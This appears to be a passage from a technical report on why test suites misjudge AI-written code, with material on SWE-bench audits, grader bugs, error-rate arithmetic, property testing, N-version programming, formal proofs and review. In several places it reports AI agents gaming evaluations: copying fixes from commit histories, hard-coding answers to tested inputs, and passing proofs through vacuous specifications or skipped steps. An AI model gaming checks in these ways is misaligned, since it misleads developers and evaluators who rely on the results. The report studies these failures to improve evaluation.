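The reviewers missed many overly strict tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least 82 of the 138 (59.4%) had tests that reject correct programs.

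The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that models often failed. A test that rejects correct programs causes failures, so bad tests will be unusually common among these tasks. Even if the other 362 tasks were all free of the problem, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%, so the true rate is at least that high.

Strict tests can also favor a model that has memorized a project. Suppose a test checks the exact name of an internal function that the bug report never mentions. A model that writes a correct fix from the report will probably use another name and fail, while one that memorized the developers' fix in training can pass. OpenAI also found that SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated. Strict tests and contamination make each other worse, because memorization helps a model most on tasks where a correct program isn't enough to pass.

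OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then found problems in it too. OpenAI used an automated pipeline to review models' attempts, the records of their failures and information about each task. It flagged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks (about 200), and engineers put the share at 34.1% (about 250). The Decoder reports that OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The audit found four kinds of defect: overly strict tests, vague task descriptions, misleading task descriptions, and weak tests. The first three can make a correct program fail or leave an agent unable to tell what a correct program would do. Weak tests let incorrect programs pass.

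A small formatting detail shows how the four differ. Suppose a program has to print a customer's name and balance on one line, and the hidden test expects two spaces between them:

- If the customer doesn't care about the spacing, the test is too strict.
- If another program will read the line and needs two spaces, the test is right, but a description that doesn't mention spacing is too vague.
- If the description gives an example with one space, it is misleading, because an agent that follows the example will fail.
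- If the test checks only that the name appears, it is too weak, and a program that prints the wrong balance will pass.

When a program fails a test over a missing space, the failure alone doesn't show whether the program, the test or the description needs correcting. Someone has to decide what the customer needs. That can be difficult, which may help explain why the engineers flagged more tasks than the pipeline did.

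The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, despite the benchmark's faults. If 30% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the faulty ones. It may have passed some because the tests were weak, guessed the missing detail in others, or copied solutions. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

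False fails also occur outside SWE-bench, as on the nine ambiguous problems in EVILGENIE.

### Errors in the grading software

The tests may be sound and the verdict still wrong, because other software has to install the tests, run them and read the results.

SWE-bench reads results from the text a test run prints. Its original parser was written for output with each test's name and result on one line, but Django sometimes prints a description on a second line. In one Django task, the parser recorded "Regression for #9362" as a test name. Yu and colleagues found errors like this in the records of more than half the tasks in both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

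Most of these errors didn't change a verdict. But UTBoost repaired the parser and found 64 wrong patches on Lite and 79 on Verified that had counted as passes. Together, the new parser and the new tests exposed 176 wrong patches on Lite and 169 on Verified. These totals are smaller than the sums of the separate counts because some patches failed both checks. On Verified, the parser therefore caused nearly half of the false passes found, and better tests alone would not have removed them.

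The corrections changed 18 of the 44 rankings on Lite and 11 of the 45 on Verified. Before the corrections, Amazon's agent led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Afterward, both scored 53.6%.

Grading software can also fail correct programs. In Le and colleagues' study of security bugs, an agent correctly repaired Fiber, a web framework written in Go, and expanded an existing test to cover the repair. The maintainers had changed the same test in their own fix, so when the grader tried to add their version, the two edits conflicted and the tests could not be installed. The grader recorded a failure without running the new tests.

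This kind of conflict affected up to about 32% of cases in one complete run. The grader can prevent it simply by restoring every file that the hidden tests will change to its original state before adding those tests. Le and colleagues now do this, and they recommend reporting installation failures separately from test failures. Without these steps, an agent can lose credit for adding a test along with a fix, as a good developer would.

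Delays in the agent's own software can look like failures of the model too. Claude Code asked a second model to check the safety of each shell command, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model, so each check delayed its command by about two minutes. On a large project, these delays could use up the time limit and leave the program unfinished. The suite would correctly fail the unfinished program, but the result would be weak evidence of the model's ability.

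### How both errors distort a pass rate

Suppose that 100 programs go through a held-out suite, and 60 of them are correct. The suite fails 10% of the correct programs and passes 20% of the wrong ones:

| | Suite passes it | Suite fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | 54 | 6 (false fails) | 60 |
| Program is wrong | 8 (false passes) | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The pass rate is 62%, close to the true figure of 60%, even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, because the false passes and false failures nearly cancel out. An accurate pass rate therefore doesn't guarantee reliable individual verdicts, which a developer needs when deciding whether to accept or reject a program.

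In general, let p be the share of programs that are correct, f the share of wrong programs that pass, and r the share of correct programs that fail. The pass rate is then

pass rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f

With the same error rates, f = 20% and r = 10%, the suite has quite different effects on weak and strong agents:

| Correct programs | Pass rate | Passing programs that are wrong | Failing programs that are correct |
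|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 47% | 3% |
| 60% | 62% | 13% | 16% |
| 95% | 86.5% | 1% | 70% |

The suite overstates the weakest agent's score by 14 points and understates the strongest one's by 8.5, so it measures the real 75-point difference between them as 52.5. The errors multiply every difference between agents' scores by 1 − f − r, which is 0.7 here.

Only slightly more than half of the weak agent's passes are correct, but nearly all of its failures are real. The strong agent's passes are nearly all correct, but bad tests cause 70% of its failures. As agents improve, a growing share of their remaining failures will come from bad tests, so it makes sense to check those failures before treating them as evidence of what the agents can't do. For the same reason, the tasks OpenAI audited in SWE-bench Verified, which models often failed, were a good place to look for overly strict tests.

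If both error rates are known, solving the formula for p gives a corrected score:

p = (pass rate − f) / (1 − f − r)

If 62% of programs pass, the estimated share that are correct is (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 60%. This estimate depends on the error rates. If f, the share of incorrect programs that pass, were 10% instead of 20%, the same pass rate would mean that 65% of the programs were correct. To estimate the two error rates, someone has to inspect a random sample of passing programs and another of failing ones. The three studies of false passes on SWE-bench covered only patches that had passed, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on tasks that models often failed, so none of them gives both rates for the whole benchmark.

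The correction also assumes that f and r are the same for every agent, which is unlikely. A strong agent's wrong programs may contain subtler faults, which the suite is more likely to miss. Errors are concentrated in particular tasks, so averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove them. For example, a test that requires two spaces will fail nearly every correct program that prints one.

A failure is easier to check than a pass because it identifies one input and one expected result, which a developer can compare with the specification in a few minutes. A pass gives no clue about where a fault might be. A developer judging a single program can therefore remove most false fails by reading the failures, but has to look for false passes by other means.

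### Why deleting strict tests can admit more wrong programs

A test that rejects some correct programs may also be the only one that catches certain wrong ones, so deleting it could let those wrong programs pass.

In the example with 100 programs, suppose that a few strict tests cause all 6 false fails, and that 10 of the 32 wrong programs that fail do so only because of those tests. If the developer deletes the tests, all 60 correct programs pass, but so do 18 wrong ones instead of 8:

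| | False fails | False passes | Pass rate | Passing programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict tests kept | 6 | 8 | 62% | 13% |
| Strict tests deleted | 0 | 18 | 78% | 23% |
| Strict tests repaired | 0 | 8 | 68% | 12% |

Deleting the tests removes every false fail but raises the number of wrong verdicts from 14 to 18 and leaves the pass rate 18 points too high. The last row is for an ideal repair, in which the tests accept every correct program and still reject the wrong ones they rejected before.

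In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues corrected 53 suites that contained over-strict tests. If they had dropped those suites instead, 501 more patches would have passed. The increase would probably have been smaller if they had deleted only the over-strict tests.

Repairing a test usually means checking less of the output. For instance, the Astropy test that checked for an exact error message could check only that the program raises an error and names the missing column. A program with different wording would then pass, and one that raised no error would still fail. If the exact wording matters, perhaps because another program reads it, the developer should keep the test and put the wording in the specification.

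Loosening a test can go too far. If the repaired Astropy test accepted any error, a program that crashed for an unrelated reason would pass. The repaired test is therefore worth running on a correct program that words the error differently, which should pass, and on a mutant that doesn't report the missing column, which should fail.

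## What can no test suite show, and which other checks help?

Even if every test in a suite is correct, the suite can't show how a program behaves on inputs the tests don't include. It also can't reveal a requirement missing from the specification, and functional tests don't measure how easy the code will be to change later. Random testing, second implementations, proofs and code review each cover some of these gaps, but none covers them all.

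### Inputs that nobody tests

For any fixed list of tests, a two-line program can pass them all:

```python
def f(x):
    return ANSWERS[x] if x in ANSWERS else whatever(x)
```

A program can pass a test suite by looking up the tested inputs in a table of expected results (`ANSWERS`) and running any function (`whatever`) on all other inputs. A held-out suite catches this cheat in practice, as it did with the lookup-table C compiler in SpecBench. But a program could still pass the held-out suite and misbehave on one secret input, such as a particular 20-character password, because a test author would have no reason to try it.

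Dijkstra (1969) argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used to show "the presence of bugs, but never to show their ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Trying all 2^54 possible pairs, at tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so it had to get all of them right.

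Faster computers don't help much. At a billion multiplications a second, Dijkstra's circuit would take about seven months to test exhaustively. Testing every pair of 64-bit integers, a common size today, would take about 10^22 years.

The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that Dijkstra's rule has exceptions, because a developer can test every input when there are few enough. The date parser from the start of this report is a partial example. Only 100 million strings consist of digits in the pattern YYYY-MM-DD, so a computer could compare the parser with a trusted calendar library on all of them in minutes. That would check every string in this pattern, but not strings with extra spaces, which have no maximum length.

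### Who knows the right answer?

Running more inputs only helps if something can tell right results from wrong ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call the procedure that does this a test oracle. They compare real oracles with an imaginary, ideal oracle that is always right. A real oracle is sound if it accepts only behaviour that the ideal oracle accepts, and complete if it accepts all such behaviour. An unsound oracle can cause false passes, and an incomplete one can cause false fails.

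The survey sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle comes from:

| Source of the oracle | Publications |
|---|---|
| A formal specification | 317 |
| Other evidence, such as an earlier version or the documentation | 245 |
| Obvious faults, such as crashes | 76 |
| No automatic oracle, so a person has to judge | 56 |

For some programs, nobody knows the right answers to test against. Suppose a program must find the shortest delivery route through 200 addresses. A tester can't easily work out the shortest route, but can list the same addresses in a different order and run the program again. If it reports 412 km the first time and 398 km the second, at least one answer is wrong. Barr and colleagues call this metamorphic testing. It catches only inconsistency, so a program that always returned the same bad route would pass.

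A specification can also omit something its author wanted. Suppose it requires a program to email every customer whose invoice is overdue, and the agent delivers one that emails each of them every hour. The program meets the specification, and it would probably also pass held-out tests written from the same sentence, because the test author had no more information than the agent. Finding this fault takes someone who knows what the reminders are for.

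### Patches that pass the tests but get rejected

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of the software's maintainers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 AI-written patches without being told where each one came from, and accepted each one or asked for changes. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

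The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Before it, the models' acceptance rates were only a third to a half of their test pass rates.

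This doesn't mean that half of the passing patches were wrong. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, and the reasons fall into two groups:

- **Functional errors.** The patch did not properly fix the bug, or it broke other code. These are false passes, and better tests could catch them.
- **Quality objections.** The code was verbose, for example, or did not follow the project's standards. Such a patch may meet the specification in full, so a functional test has no reason to fail it.

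METR found both kinds, and the proportions varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, while GPT-5 was much weaker on it than the Anthropic models. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier estimates that 5% to 20% of SWE-bench patches that pass the tests are wrong.

The quality objections were not all minor. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to one they would merge. Even when METR counted every patch that passed the tests and was rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were about half of their test scores. About 85% of the human fixes reached 80%.

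The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, and newer models may do better.

In the review, the maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one bug. OpenAI's audit found far more over-strict tests, but neither study used a random sample.

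### Code that gets worse as agents extend it

Quality matters most when someone has to change the code again. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 problems divided into 196 stages. In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later stages add JavaScript and C++, searches for code structure, automatic fixes, and finally three more languages. At each stage after the first, the agent continues from its own code but has no record of its earlier conversation. It never sees the hidden tests or their results.

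None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of the stages. Requiring a model to pass every test is harsh because each stage repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages when only the tests for new features were counted.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. One measure, which they call erosion, is high when a few complicated functions contain most of the program's logic. Each function f gets a weight:

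weight(f) = CC(f) × √(lines of code in f)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branches plus one. Erosion is the share of the total weight that comes from functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one 36-line function with a CC of 12 and three 9-line functions with a CC of 4 each. The large function weighs 72 and the small ones weigh 12 each, so erosion is 72 out of 108, or 67%.

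| | Agents' code | 473 human-written Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Lines flagged as duplicated or wasteful | 44% | 19% |
| Histories in which erosion increased | 77% | 53% |

In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The function handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, and the model never moved the shared logic into a separate function.

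The comparison with human code is somewhat unfair. The researchers based the rules for wasteful code partly on patterns they had seen in agents' code, so human code would trigger them less. A stage also adds a whole feature, while a human commit may change a few lines. The rise in erosion during agents' runs is better evidence than the difference in averages.

The study also doesn't show that erosion causes failures. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but it passed every test in 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%. Cost per stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, though later stages may be harder. A developer who expects to keep changing a program could learn more by having an agent add a feature and testing the result than by measuring erosion.

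### Properties and random inputs

A property is a statement that must hold for every input. In property-based testing, a tool generates many random inputs and checks the property on each one, so nobody has to supply the right outputs.

For a function that sorts whole numbers, one obvious property is that the output is in order. But an empty list is always in order, which is how GenProg's faulty repair passed. A second property has to require the same numbers, each appearing as many times as in the input:

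```python
from collections import Counter

def check(sort, numbers):
    result = sort(list(numbers))
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))  # in order
    assert Counter(result) == Counter(numbers)              # same numbers
```

`Counter` counts how often each number appears. For the input [3, 1, 3], the two properties give these results:

| Output | In order | Same numbers |
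|---|---|---|
| [] | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes |
| [1, 3] | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes |

Only one list can satisfy both properties, so together they fully specify the output. The check gives the function a copy of the list because a function could otherwise empty the original and return it. Both properties would then hold, since the check would be comparing an empty list with itself.

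These properties are useful as visible tests because the tool generates new inputs each time, so an agent that sees the properties can't memorise the answers. But few programs have properties as complete as these. A natural property for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but a program that never compresses anything also satisfies it. Random inputs can also miss a fault. If the tool generates lists of up to 100 numbers, it won't catch a sorting function that fails only on lists of 10,000.

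Fuzzing also runs a program on many random or altered inputs, but usually checks only for crashes, hangs and memory errors. These are faults in almost any program, so fuzzing needs hardly any specification. It is good at finding security holes but misses wrong answers that look normal. A fuzzer could send the date parser "2023-02-29" a thousand times without reporting that it accepts a day that doesn't exist.

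### Comparing independently written programs

If two programmers write the same program separately, a developer can run both versions on a million inputs and examine only the cases where they disagree. In N-version programming, the finished system runs three or more versions and takes a majority vote. Both methods rely on the versions making different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its outputs with those of a trusted version.

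Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of those cases. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry.

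In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. They combined five agent products with 23 models, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the initial 200 tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures in a million inputs | 6 | 27 |
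| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' most common mistake was also geometric. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but the points fit inside a circle of radius 5. Using a different programming language often didn't help. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

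Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But the program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average, which would be 173 without it. Voting works very well when only one program is wrong, but it can't correct a mistake that two of the three share. About 32% of the groups still failed on some inputs, compared with 44% of the single programs.

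*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across 224 programming-contest problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. That gain was 44% of what independent failures would have allowed, and the figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

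Comparing the program with a second one written by a different model is an easy way to find faults, since every disagreement shows that at least one program is wrong or the specification is unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence that the programs are correct, particularly where the specification is easy to misunderstand.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can show that a program is correct for every input without running it. In *EWD268*, Dijkstra presents such a proof, based only on the program's text, as the alternative to testing. Today, a developer can write the requirements as a formal specification, in a language precise enough for software to check. A person or an AI model then writes the program and the proof, and a proof checker accepts them only if the program meets the specification.

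In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, the specification for sorting is:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

The two `ensures` lines state the same properties as before, but the checker proves them for every possible list. If the developer forgets the last line, a method that always returns an empty list passes the checker.

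This removes much of the reason for hiding tests. An agent can read the formal specification and try any number of times, because the checker rejects programs that work only on particular examples. The agent can still exploit anything the specification fails to require.

AI models can already write many small verified programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), 2025 models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 received formal specifications and succeeded on 82.2% of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2% in Verus (a checker for Rust programs) and 26.8% in Lean (a language for writing programs and proofs). *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that success rates on DafnyBench, an older set of 782 programs, have risen substantially from 68% at the benchmark's release.

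Starting from ordinary prose is harder because the model has to write the formal specification too. In *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026), five of six models produced no verified Dafny programs when given only a description of the problem. The sixth, Gemma 4-31B, solved up to 54.55% of the problems with five attempts at each. The models named in the results are open ones that anyone can download, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models.

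Larger verified programs have started to appear. In *Lean* (2026), De Moura, Lean's chief architect, presents a version of the compression library zlib that an AI model translated into Lean and proved correct. The theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, for any data under 1 GiB and any compression level.

That is a strong guarantee against losing data, but the theorem does not prove that the compressed file is smaller, that other programs can open it, or that decompression deals safely with a damaged file. The library also passed zlib's test suite, which is useful evidence about some of the behaviour the theorem does not cover.

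A proof also relies on the software underneath the program. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* examines this library, which it says ten agents built and proved on their own. One Hacker News commenter says the library had several bugs, while another objects that a fault in Lean's runtime (the software that runs Lean programs) is not a flaw in the proof. Forum comments are weak evidence, but a program can be proved correct and still crash because of a fault in the runtime.

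Agents can also game proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) lists checks for specifications that require nothing of the result, requirements that are always true, and commands that let a program skip part of its proof. A developer can look for weak requirements by checking that the specification rejects wrong answers, such as an empty list for the sorting method. This is mutation testing applied to the specification. It also helps if the agent that writes the program can't edit the specification.

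Trying to prove a property of a program can uncover bugs even when the proof fails. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that an automated system wrote specifications and proved more than 1,200 theorems about three existing codebases, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems is a poor measure of how much of the software they cover, since many could be about minor details.

Claude's C Compiler shows the limits of proof on a larger scale. De Moura, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), says that AI can't yet prove such a compiler correct. When SpecBench tested the compiler, its main fault was accepting invalid programs. Even a proof that it translates every valid program correctly would not have revealed this, unless the formal specification also required it to reject invalid ones.

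### Human and model review

A reviewer can notice problems that nobody thought to specify, such as the hourly emails to customers with overdue invoices. In the Microsoft experiment, a reviewer could have seen that the web page contained its own sorting code instead of using the library, even though every test passed.

However, human reviewers are inconsistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of human-written fixes that their own projects had already merged. Some of those rejections may reflect changing standards or the missing automated checks, but a single reviewer's decision is still an uncertain guide to a patch's quality.

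Size is also a problem. The human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, while Claude's C Compiler has 186,000 lines. A model can read that much code far faster than a person. But model judges can accept a plausible excuse for a wrong program, and several models may overlook the same fault.

Human reviewers may therefore be more useful reading the specification and the list of requirements than reading all of the code. A reviewer can fairly easily notice if one of the two `ensures` lines for sorting is missing, but would have little chance of finding every fault in a large program by reading it.
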